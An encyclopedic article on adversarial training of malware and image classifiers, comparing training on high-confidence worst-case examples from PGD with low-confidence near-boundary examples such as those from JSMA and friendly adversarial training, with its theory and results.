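# High-confidence and low-confidence adversarial examples in adversarial training

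## Adversarial training and what an attack's confidence means

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. During training, an attack algorithm alters some of the training inputs so that the current model misclassifies them, and the model then trains on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method largely on image classifiers and have since applied it to malware detection, where attackers have a motive to disguise their programs.

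An altered input can fool a model narrowly or by a wide margin. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) trained more than a thousand Android malware detectors and found no reliable benefit from following the usual advice to train on inputs that fool the model by a wide margin.

### Classifiers, loss and confidence

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. A malware detector has two classes, malware and benign. Its input is often a list with one entry for each feature a program might have, 1 if the program has the feature and 0 if it does not. For an Android app, the features include the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and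 colleagues, 2020) represents each app as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, one for each of the 10,000 most frequent features in Drebin, a widely used collection of Android apps.

The decision boundary is the set of points where the two scores are equal. The score margin $m$ is the benign score minus the malware score. A neural network usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and with two classes the probability of malware is $p = 1/(1+e^{m})$. At the boundary, $m = 0$ and $p = 0.5$.

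Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. For a malware sample, this is $-\ln p$, which equals $\ln(1+e^{m})$. At the decision boundary the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so the model classifies any malware sample with a higher loss as benign.

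Suppose an attacker disguises the same malware program in two ways. The detector gives the first version a 0.45 probability of being malware, for a loss of 0.80, and the second a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. Both evade detection and count equally in a tally of successful evasions, but they differ in confidence, which is how strongly the model favours the wrong class. The first is a low-confidence example, just across the decision boundary, and the second is a high-confidence example, far on the wrong side. The terms are relative, with no natural cut-off between them.

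Researchers measure confidence by the loss or by the score margin $m$. In a two-class detector the choice hardly matters, because the loss rises whenever $m$ rises (here $m$ is 0.2 and 6.9). With more classes the two measures can disagree, because the loss depends on every class's score and the margin depends on only two. Comparing confidence between models requires more care, because multiplying all of a detector's scores by ten makes every margin ten times as large without changing any decision.

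The two versions also differ less in their effect on training than in their loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude $1-p$, which is 0.55 for the first version and 0.999 for the second. The high-confidence version has almost nine times the loss but less than twice the slope.

### Training against an attack

An adversarial example is an input altered within set limits so that a classifier mislabels it. For images, the limits usually keep the change too small to notice. Malware must still work after the change, so *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) let the attacker add features but never remove them. With three features, the malware sample [1,0,0] has four allowed versions: itself, [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1]. The number doubles with every absent feature, so checking every version is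 infeasible at realistic sizes. Li and colleagues also allowed removals, reasoning that attackers can both insert and delete features.

A second limit is the perturbation bound ε, the largest change allowed. For binary features, it is normally the maximum number of features that may change, measured by the ℓ0 distance. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) explain in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* that the measure common for images, the largest change to any single feature, equals 1 as soon as one feature flips, so it doesn't limit how many others flip.

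Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. For a training set of $n$ inputs it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its true label, $\delta_i$ is the alteration to the input, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed alterations, and $L$ is the loss. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed alteration with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. If the highest loss is small for every input, no allowed attack can succeed. This guarantee holds only to the extent that the search finds the worst case, and no practical method is sure to find it for a neural network.

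In the malware version of the formula, Al-Dujaili and colleagues run the inner search only on malware. They leave benign programs unaltered in training, since the developers of those programs have no reason to make them look like malware.

Adversarial retraining is a simpler procedure that often goes by a similar name. The defender attacks a finished model, adds the successful adversarial examples to the training data and trains again. Those examples target the old model's weak points, so they may no longer work once the decision boundary moves, and the defender does not search for new weak points. Adversarial training runs the attack against the current parameters at each step. Al-Dujaili and colleagues wrote in 2018 that earlier malware studies had only used retraining. Usage varies in older papers. For example, Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, group "adversarial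 training" with iterative retraining as a heuristic defence and discuss the min-max formula separately, under robust optimisation.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for the inner maximisation. It starts at the input or at a random allowed point near it. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each feature, and takes a step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed region, the algorithm returns to the nearest allowed point, which is the projection in its name. For images Mądry and colleagues write one round as

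$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. The loop runs for a set number of rounds, and in their experiments the loss climbed quickly and then levelled off. Nothing in the loop checks whether the model already has the input wrong. PGD crosses the decision boundary and keeps going.

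A gradient step can set a binary feature such as "requests the camera" to 0.3, although an app either requests the camera or doesn't. Al-Dujaili and colleagues allow such fractions during the search and round them at the end. Deterministic rounding applies one threshold to all features, while randomised rounding draws a separate threshold for each. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) gives the example of a value of 0.7, which randomised rounding turns into 1 with a probability of 70%. The algorithm then restores any original feature that the rounding removed, and keeps the result only if its loss exceeds that of the unaltered program. Al-Dujaili and colleagues also proposed methods that move directly from one binary vector to another. One of them, bit coordinate ascent, switches on the feature with the steepest gradient at each step and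 returns the vector that had the highest loss.

Bostani and colleagues took their PGD from Li and colleagues, who rescale the gradient before each step. The gradient of the loss contains the factor $1-p$, which is close to zero when the detector is nearly certain, and right, that a program is malware. Without rescaling, the search would then barely move. One variant changes only the feature with the steepest gradient, another changes all features in proportion to their gradients, and a third changes all of them by the same amount. A fourth leaves the scaling to Adam, a common optimiser. The alteration stays fractional until the last round, when the algorithm picks the nearest allowed binary vector. That vector may not be the one with the highest loss, so PGD approximates the inner maximisation less closely on binary features than on images.

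### The saliency-map attack

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) has a different objective. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, set out to find the smallest alteration that makes a network output a chosen target class. Their algorithm repeats three operations:

1. It computes the Jacobian, a table of how each output probability responds to each input feature.
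2. It turns the table into a saliency map, which scores each feature by its usefulness to the attacker.
3. It changes the feature or features with the top score.

The loop ends when the network outputs the target class or when the alteration reaches its permitted maximum.

For target class $t$ and output probabilities $F$, the saliency of feature $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

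provided that increasing the feature raises the target's probability and does not raise the others' total; otherwise it is zero. On handwritten digits few single pixels passed a test of this kind, so Papernot and colleagues changed pixels in pairs. They reached the target class 97.10% of the time while altering 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784.

The malware version of the attack is simpler. As Podschwadt and Takabi describe it, each step adds the absent feature with the largest gradient towards the benign class, and the attack stops when the sample is misclassified or it reaches the limit on changes. In a two-class detector, this simplification doesn't change which feature the attack picks. The two probabilities sum to one, so a change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and the saliency score reduces to the square of a single gradient.

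JSMA then turns out to be a close relative of one form of PGD. The gradient of the loss in feature $i$ is $(1-p)\,\partial m/\partial x_i$, and the gradient of the benign probability is $p(1-p)\,\partial m/\partial x_i$. Both are largest at the same feature. Li and colleagues point out that their single-feature PGD becomes bit coordinate ascent when the attacker may only add features. From the same starting point, that attack and JSMA would choose the same features in the same order, and would part company only where JSMA stops. The other PGD variants move many features at once and differ from JSMA in direction as well. (Some researchers also stop PGD early, near the boundary, and train on the result.)

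### What a larger bound does

In an invented detector, each added feature raises the margin by a fixed amount. A malware sample starts at $m = -2.0$, which corresponds to a 0.88 probability of being malware. The two absent features most useful to the attack add 1.1 each to the margin, the next three add 2.8 in total, and the next five add 3.9 in total. The table compares an attack that stops at the first misclassification, as JSMA does, with one that keeps raising the loss until it has made all the changes the bound allows, as PGD tends to.

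| Bound ε | Stops once misclassified: changes, loss | Uses the whole bound: changes, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.34 (still detected) | 1, 0.34 (still detected) |
| 2 | 2, 0.80 | 2, 0.80 |
| 5 | 2, 0.80 | 5, 3.05 |
| 10 | 2, 0.80 | 10, 6.90 |

The right-hand column rises because every change allowed under a small bound is also allowed under a larger one, so the maximum possible loss can only stay the same or increase. PGD only approximates that maximum, and a particular run can fall short of it. For JSMA, the bound matters only while the sample is still classified as malware, so a larger bound lets attacks succeed that would otherwise have failed but doesn't change those that have already succeeded.

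Bostani and colleagues checked this on ten randomly chosen malware samples and a neural network trained without adversarial training. PGD examples had a higher loss than JSMA examples, and raising ε from 5 to 10 increased the loss for PGD but left it stable for JSMA. The test was small, with only two bounds, but the team reports the same pattern in other subsets, and it is what one would expect from the stopping rules.

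### Minimum distance and maximum confidence

The contrast between JSMA and PGD is an instance of an older one. Biggio and Roli trace it to two research groups with different purposes. Their own group, working on spam and malware, wanted to evade detectors and asked for the input that a classifier gets wrong with maximum confidence, within a limit on the changes:

$$\max_{x'}\; \left[\max_{l\neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x')\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x') \le d_{\max}$$

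where $f_k$ is the score of the true class $k$ and $d$ measures distance. The quantity in brackets is the score margin again. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, studying what deep networks learn, looked instead for the smallest change that alters the output: minimise $d(x,x')$ subject to $f(x') \neq f(x)$. A minimum-distance attack ends close to the boundary by construction. *Evaluating the Evaluators* uses current names for the same split, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calling them minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks.

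Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. An attacker who may change up to fifty features of a malware sample has no reason to stop at three, even if three are enough to evade detection. They argue that minimal changes are good for studying how sensitive a model is, but that a security test should assume the attacker makes all the changes allowed.

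Intermediate cases exist. The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimises distance plus a weighted penalty,

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $Z$ denotes the raw scores before softmax. The penalty stops falling once the target class leads by $\kappa$, after which only the distance is left to reduce. The parameter κ is therefore a margin that the experimenter orders in advance. Setting it to zero gives an ordinary minimum-distance attack, and setting it to 6.9 in the two-class detector would ask for the disguised program with a loss of 6.9.

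Carlini and Wagner wanted high-confidence examples because they were interested in transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. Examples made on an unprotected network also fooled one protected by defensive distillation, then a promising defence. Later work mostly agrees that higher confidence improves transfer but requires a larger alteration. *TREND* (2020) found that examples made at κ = 0 were tailored to one network and transferred poorly, while κ = 30 improved transfer and increased the size of the alteration. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes the same trade-off for maximum-confidence attacks in general. The relation was weaker against real computer vision systems, and *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) concludes that κ is neither a good measure of transferability nor a good means of increasing it.

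All of this concerns attacking or testing a model. The security argument for maximum confidence does not establish whether the examples that make the hardest test are also the best ones to train on.

### Four meanings of a strong attack

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "strong", which has several meanings. Mądry and colleagues call adversarial examples strong when they fool a model with high confidence after only a small change, which makes strength chiefly a matter of loss. Biggio and Roli define an attack's strength as the amount of alteration allowed, so a larger ε is by definition a stronger attack. Papernot and colleagues rank adversaries by what they know, from those with the training data and the full network down to those who have only seen some inputs with their outputs. Many comparisons of attacks use only the success rate.

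These four quantities can vary separately. Podschwadt and Takabi tested attacks on a version of Drebin cut down to 500 features. JSMA evaded the detector 33% of the time and changed an average of 1.89 features, while a rounded multi-step gradient attack, a relative of PGD, evaded it 15% of the time and changed an average of 7.16. About 6% of the malware evaded the detector without any attack. On a second, much smaller dataset, both attacks succeeded every time. The success rate does not measure how far past the boundary the successful examples landed.

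The attacker's knowledge is the trickiest of the four. Li and colleagues show that, for a given bound, an attacker with partial knowledge cannot cause more loss than the worst that an attacker who knows the whole model could cause. Consistent with this result, their own defended system averaged 98.49% accuracy against attackers with partial knowledge and 89.14% against attackers with full knowledge. But the result assumes that both attackers can make the same alterations and that the better-informed one finds the best of them. Attacks on real programs often differ in the alterations they can make, and Bostani and colleagues report cases in which an attack that could only query the detector did more damage than one with complete access.

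The min-max formula fixes the set of allowed alterations in advance and gives the search full access to the model, so one attack can be stronger than another only by reaching a higher loss.

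## The case for training on the worst-case examples

A model that withstands the most damaging allowed alteration withstands all the others. Mądry and colleagues used this idea to make the case for training on worst-case examples. They argued that a low loss on these examples limits what any allowed attack can achieve, and that training on them is a valid way to lower that loss. They recommended using a sufficiently large network and the strongest possible adversary.

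### From low loss to a guarantee

Every misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, because the model gives the true class a probability of at most one half. If ρ is the average loss over the worst-case versions of $n$ inputs, it follows that

$$\text{share of inputs that an allowed attack can flip} \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{\ln 2}$$

An average worst-case loss of 0.07 would mean that attackers could succeed on at most about 10% of the inputs, whether they used gradients, queries or guesswork. This bound applies only to the inputs in the average and the allowed alterations. If the search misses the highest loss for some inputs, the measured average is too low, and attackers can succeed on a larger share of inputs than the bound suggests.

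Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD searches by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can fail to find worst-case examples. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trained a network to withstand a small change to every pixel of a handwritten digit, then tested it with a cap on the total change instead. PGD found no adversarial examples, even when the cap was loose enough to change which digit a person would see. An attack that used no gradients showed that the network was much more fragile. The first layer had learned to apply thresholds to the pixels, which probably kept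 PGD from getting a useful gradient.

### Danskin's theorem

The worst-case alteration depends on the model's parameters, so it can change whenever they do. This makes it unclear how to lower the worst-case loss by ordinary training. Let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss on one input with alteration δ, and let $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta} g(\theta,\delta)$. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, covers the case in which a single alteration δ* attains the maximum:

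$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

The defender can therefore find the worst-case example, hold it fixed and take a normal training step on it. The theorem does not cover the gradient at an example with lower loss, and this is the most specific theoretical reason for preferring PGD examples to JSMA examples.

The result requires a loss that varies smoothly with the parameters, a search that finds the global maximum, and only one maximiser. Many networks fail the first condition because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues replied that training practically never lands exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only local maxima, so they treated a local maximum as the true maximum of a smaller region, where training at least reduces the loss at that example. This much weakens the case for worst-case examples,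 because any adversarial example, including one from JSMA, is the worst case within some small enough region.

The third condition led to an error. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary, that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, even when several maximisers tie. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this. Cevher (2023), a member of the same team, gives a short counterexample in the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. Let the loss be θδ, with δ ranging from −1 to 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ ties. Picking δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a training step moves θ to, say, −0.1. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.1. A smaller step still raises the loss, but by less.

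A malware detector could face the same problem with two equally effective disguises if learning to catch one made the other more effective. Exact ties would be rare if the parameters were random, but training tends to produce them because it lowers the detector's loss on the most effective disguise until another disguise has the same loss.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that combines several worst-case examples at each step. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, it increased robustness faster early in training. But they report that PGD training still works better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common design, and that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher likewise says that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* made a similar argument in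 2019. It accepts that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the search is inexact, but reports good robustness, at least against the type of alteration used in training.

An inexact search can do more harm than these replies suggest. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires at least one truly optimal example. It describes a case in which a suboptimal example gives a gradient of zero, so training stalls. How often this happens is an empirical question.

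### One-step attacks against PGD

Earlier defenses often trained networks on examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full perturbation bound in a single step. Mądry and colleagues compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD) on the handwritten digits of MNIST, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network trained on FGSM classified 99.9% of FGSM-attacked digits correctly and none of the PGD-attacked ones. A network trained on PGD correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits, 95.6% of FGSM-attacked digits, and 89.3% of digits in their hardest test, which used 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

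The CIFAR-10 experiments allowed pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and tested a standard network and a version ten times as wide.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, no attack | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard width, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard width, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, no attack | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
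| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks did better on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM produces a narrow range of alterations, and the networks learned to recognise them. With a smaller perturbation bound, FGSM and PGD find similar examples, so FGSM becomes a reasonable attack to train on.

These results show that training with a poor search for adversarial examples can leave a model with no real robustness, but they are weaker evidence that the examples' confidence matters. FGSM uses the whole bound, as PGD can, rather than stopping at the decision boundary, and differs from PGD mainly in taking one step instead of many. The study did not compare full PGD with a multi-step attack that stops at the first misclassification, which would have tested the effect of confidence more directly.

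From the start, the advice to use the strongest attack came with the condition that the network be large enough. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn the task with standard training, but when trained on PGD examples they predicted the same digit for every image.

On CIFAR-10, the extra width cut the final training loss on PGD examples from 1.11 to 0.0218. If PGD had found the true maxima, a loss that low would mean that attackers could make the network misclassify at most 3.1% of the training images. Even if that bound held, it did not carry over to the test set, where the network misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

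### Image robustness since 2017

The 2017 figures are now well out of date. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as widely accepted. In April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 model had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at the same perturbation bound that Mądry's group used. The model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. It is much larger than the network Mądry's group used and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

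The leaderboard does not list which attack each model trained on, but the usual recipes are variants of PGD training. One of them, TRADES, searches for the altered image whose output differs most from the original's. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) used ten-step searches for PGD training, TRADES and another common method, MART. Multi-step search has thus remained normal practice for images, though the record model's lead also reflects its size and data.

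### PAD and the search for a malware guarantee

Al-Dujaili and colleagues had brought the min-max formula to malware in 2018, but without any assurance that their search came close to the worst case. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, tried to supply one. Their premise is that, if both the search and the training converge, the model can also withstand attacks less effective than the one it trained on. (The experiments of Bostani and colleagues put this premise in doubt.)

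PAD adds a second network that scores how unusual an app's feature vector looks. It learns from real apps and from copies in which at least half the features have been set to their maximum value. Its design makes the score ψ a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the input. An attacker now has to fool the malware detector without raising this score too far, so the search maximises

$$J(x') = L(\theta,x',y) - \lambda\,\psi(x')$$

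where λ sets the weight of the second network. The loss surface on its own may have many peaks, and subtracting a steep enough bowl leaves only one. More exactly, suppose the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most $a$, and that of ψ at a rate between $b$ and $c$. Then $J$ is concave whenever λb > a, and a gradient search cannot get stuck on a lesser peak.

For a search of $T$ steps over $d$ features, which starts at $x$ and ends at $x'$, the team proves that

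$$\frac{J(x^*)-J(x')}{J(x^*)-J(x)} \;\le\; \exp\left(-\frac{T}{d}\cdot\frac{\lambda b-a}{\lambda c+a}\right)$$

where $x^*$ is the true maximum. The left side is the part of the possible gain that the search has missed. This guarantee is very weak at realistic sizes. PAD uses 10,000 features, and the last fraction is below 1, so the theorem assures a 100-step search of less than 1% of the possible gain. Real searches may do far better, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

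A second theorem shows that over $N$ rounds of training, the average gradient of the worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, down to a floor set by the error of the search. A small gradient means that training has settled, though possibly at a high loss. Both theorems assume a smooth network, so the team replaced ReLU with a smoother function. They also checked the curvature of $J$ on 100 apps from each of their two datasets. $J$ was strongly concave in some directions, but some upward curvature remained on one dataset, Malscan, so the condition for a single peak did not fully hold.

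Li, Cui and colleagues search by combining the single-feature, proportional and equal-change forms of PGD. At each step the algorithm tries all three moves, rounds the results and keeps the one with the highest $J$. The table gives some of their Malscan results, and every row after the first shows robust accuracy.

| Test | No defence | Trained on equal-change PGD | Trained on the worst of three PGD attacks | PAD |
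|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean F1 | 97.73% | 96.96% | 95.65% | 95.75% |
| Equal-change PGD | 0% | 99.16% | 99.52% | 99.45% |
| Single-feature PGD | 0% | 6.00% | 71.68% | 84.87% |
| Worst of three PGD attacks, repeated five times | 0% | 1.65% | 47.07% | 83.45% |
| Mimicry with 30 benign apps | 7.00% | 39.94% | 52.48% | 53.68% |

The detector trained on equal-change PGD withstood that attack almost perfectly but did very poorly against single-feature PGD. Using several forms of PGD to search for training examples helped a lot, as the worst-case view predicts. PAD's further gain is harder to interpret because its second network can both flag suspicious inputs and shape the training examples.

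The paper's headline result is that PAD kept accuracy above 83.45% against 27 attacks, with clean accuracy down by less than 2.16 percentage points. The 83.45% figure comes from Malscan; on Drebin, the lowest accuracy across 30 attacks was 81.18%. Both attack counts exclude the mimicry attacks that drew on the most benign apps. A mimicry attack makes malware resemble a benign app and queries the detector to find which imitation evades detection. With 30 benign apps to copy, mimicry cut PAD's robust accuracy to 53.68% on Malscan and 74.27% on Drebin.

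Mimicry does not use gradients or try to maximise the loss, yet it fooled PAD on malware that the repeated PGD search had failed to disguise. These samples made up at least 29% of all the Malscan malware tested. If both attacks kept to the same allowed changes, the gradient search missed many adversarial examples, and the losses it found were not true maxima.

How much performance drops on clean data also depends on the measure. Only 5,560 of the 47,893 apps in the Drebin experiment were malicious, so a small rise in false alarms hardly affects accuracy but substantially lowers the F1 score, which fell by 6.02 points to 90.43%. Giving adversarial examples ten times the weight in training raised robust accuracy against the 30-app mimicry attack to 85.27% but lowered F1 to 78.06%.

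In another of their results, a rival defence trained on heavy attacks did poorly against a lighter one. The defence used a second network, trained to recognise examples from a mixture of PGD attacks, which alter a program heavily. On Malscan it stopped 98.55% of such examples, but only 26.68% of those from an attack that stopped altering a program as soon as it fooled the malware detector. This shows that the benefit of training on heavy examples need not extend to light ones. It does not refute adversarial training, because this defence trained on a fixed set of examples made against an undefended model.

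### Discrete features and small models

Danskin's theorem needs smoothness in the model's parameters, not in the input, so binary features do not in themselves break it. They do make the worst-case example harder to find. The evidence that PGD runs end at similar losses comes from images, whose pixels can change by tiny amounts, and the PAD table shows that different forms of PGD can give very different results on malware. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) raises the descent problem, in which a step computed from the worst-case example can increase the worst-case loss, for text, another discrete input.

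Worst-case examples are easy to find for a linear detector. Each feature contributes a fixed amount to the score margin, so an attacker limited only in the number of changes picks the ones that reduce the margin most. But *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that training may never converge when a linear classifier and an attacker keep making their best responses to each other, even though a unique robust solution exists.

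Small neural networks have the capacity problem seen in the MNIST experiments. The PAD malware detector has two hidden layers of 200 units each, making it much smaller than the networks that lead the image rankings. Good results for PGD training on large image models do not show that a detector of this size has enough capacity to learn from the hardest examples.

### Loss is not error

Defenders care about how many attacks succeed, and they use the loss as a proxy for that number. Robey and colleagues argue that this proxy works for the defender, who minimizes the loss, but not for the attacker, who maximizes it. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits the error, but an attacker can raise it without causing any error.

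Cevher illustrates this with an example that has four classes, the first of which is correct. The model gives one altered image probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, so it misclassifies the image, with a loss of 0.71. It gives another image 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so it classifies that one correctly, but with a higher loss of 1.35. An attack that maximises the loss would choose the second image and fail to cause a misclassification.

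Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the score margin while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10, with ten-step searches, the best checkpoints from PGD and BETA training had 44.36% and 44.32% robust accuracy against a strong adaptive form of PGD. By the end of training, robust accuracy had fallen to 42.62% with PGD and 44.12% with BETA. BETA largely avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images falls as training continues, but it did not raise peak robust accuracy. The flaw in the theory seems to have done little harm to PGD training, provided the defender stopped training at the right time.

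This form of the objection does not apply to a two-class malware detector, because the same example maximises both the loss and the margin. BETA also searches for the largest margin, so it does not support training on low-confidence examples.

The distinction between loss and error weakens the case for high confidence. An adversarial example with a loss of 0.80 counts as one error, the same as one with a loss of 6.9. The bound on the share of inputs that an attacker can flip also holds if the defender averages the loss over low-confidence examples, since each successful one still contributes at least ln 2. For this bound, the attack has to find an adversarial example wherever one exists, but it doesn't have to go far past the decision boundary.

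## The case for training on examples near the decision boundary

Adversarial examples far past the decision boundary may be so hard to learn that training on them makes the model worse at classifying ordinary inputs. A defender could instead stop the search for each example soon after the first misclassification, which yields low-confidence examples. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) built friendly adversarial training (FAT) on this idea in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, aiming for better clean accuracy at about the same robustness.

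An earlier hint came from DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016. It looks for the smallest change that flips the output, so its examples lie just across the decision boundary. Fine-tuning trained networks on these examples made them harder to fool, while fine-tuning on the larger changes made by FGSM made some of them easier to fool. Fine-tuning on DeepFool changes stretched to two or three times their length also gave less robust networks. However, the team measured robustness with DeepFool itself. They also trained on a fixed set of examples, which makes this adversarial retraining rather than adversarial training.

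### Friendly adversarial training

FAT keeps the outer minimisation of standard adversarial training and replaces the inner maximisation. For an input $x$ with true label $y$, it looks for

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x'\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} L(\theta,x',y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x',y)-\min_{y'}L(\theta,x',y')\ge\rho$$

where $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of allowed versions of the input and ρ is a small positive number. The constraint compares the loss on the true label with the loss on the label that the model prefers. With cross-entropy, this difference is exactly the score margin $m$, so the model has to favour the wrong class by at least ρ. Among the versions that meet this condition, the defender takes the one with the lowest loss. If no allowed version fools the model, FAT uses the one with the highest loss.

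In a two-class detector with continuous features, the search would normally return a version with $m = \rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, its loss is 0.80, whether the worst allowed version has a loss of 0.9 or 6.9. Measured by loss, these are low-confidence examples, although Zhang and colleagues call them "confidently misclassified", meaning only that they clear the margin $\rho$.

In practice, FAT approximates this search by stopping PGD early. The algorithm, PGD-K-τ, takes at most $K$ steps, of which τ come after the model first gets the input wrong. It starts from the unaltered input and repeats the following loop:

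1. It checks the model's prediction. If the model is wrong and τ is zero, it stops and returns the current version.
2. If the model is wrong and τ is above zero, it lowers τ by one.
3. It takes an ordinary PGD step and projects the result back into the allowed region.
4. It lowers $K$ by one and stops if $K$ has reached zero.

With τ = 0, the search stops at the first misclassification, as in JSMA, but unlike in JSMA, each step can change every pixel. An image that the model already misclassifies is then used for training unaltered, because the search checks for misclassification before taking a step. With τ = K, the search is ordinary PGD.

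Zhang and colleagues use τ times the step size to approximate ρ. The approximation is loose because τ times the step size is a distance in the input, while ρ is a difference in loss. So the same τ gives higher-confidence examples where the loss is steeper.

Early stopping also saves computation, because each PGD step needs a backward pass through the network. The saving shrinks as the network becomes more robust during training, because PGD then needs more steps to find an adversarial example.

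### What the upper bound proves

Zhang and colleagues support their method with a theorem. Let $R_{\text{rob}}$ be the probability that some allowed alteration makes the model wrong. For any loss that is at least 1 on every mistake and never negative,

$$R_{\text{rob}} \le \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[L^*(\theta,x',y)\right]$$

$$L^* = \begin{cases}\min L(\theta,x',y)+\rho & \text{if the model gets } x' \text{ wrong}\\ \max L(\theta,x',y) & \text{if it gets } x' \text{ right}\end{cases}$$

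The proof splits $R_{\text{rob}}$ into the error on unaltered inputs and the error on inputs that the model gets right but an attacker can flip. The clean loss bounds the first part. The loss on the altered version bounds the second, since it is at least 1 whenever that version fools the model. (Cross-entropy meets this condition once divided by ln 2.)

By the theorem, a low loss on low-confidence examples limits successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that their bound is tighter than the one behind TRADES, which uses the maximum loss throughout. A tighter bound gives a better estimate of a given model's robustness, but it doesn't show that training on friendly examples produces a more robust model than training on worst-case ones. The bound also fails where early-stopped PGD misses an adversarial example.

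The tightness also has a drawback for training. In the two-class case above, every input that an attacker can flip, whether narrowly or by a wide margin, adds the same amount to the second term. After a training step lowers the loss on one friendly example, the next search may find another with the same loss. The bound therefore doesn't reflect progress on an input until the attacker can no longer flip it. Danskin's theorem doesn't cover training steps on friendly examples.

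### Cross-over mixture

The practical argument for FAT is that worst-case examples can be too hard to learn. PGD may push an altered image of one class so far across the boundary that it lands among the unaltered images of another. Zhang and colleagues call this cross-over mixture. The model then has to give different labels to inputs that it represents in nearly the same way.

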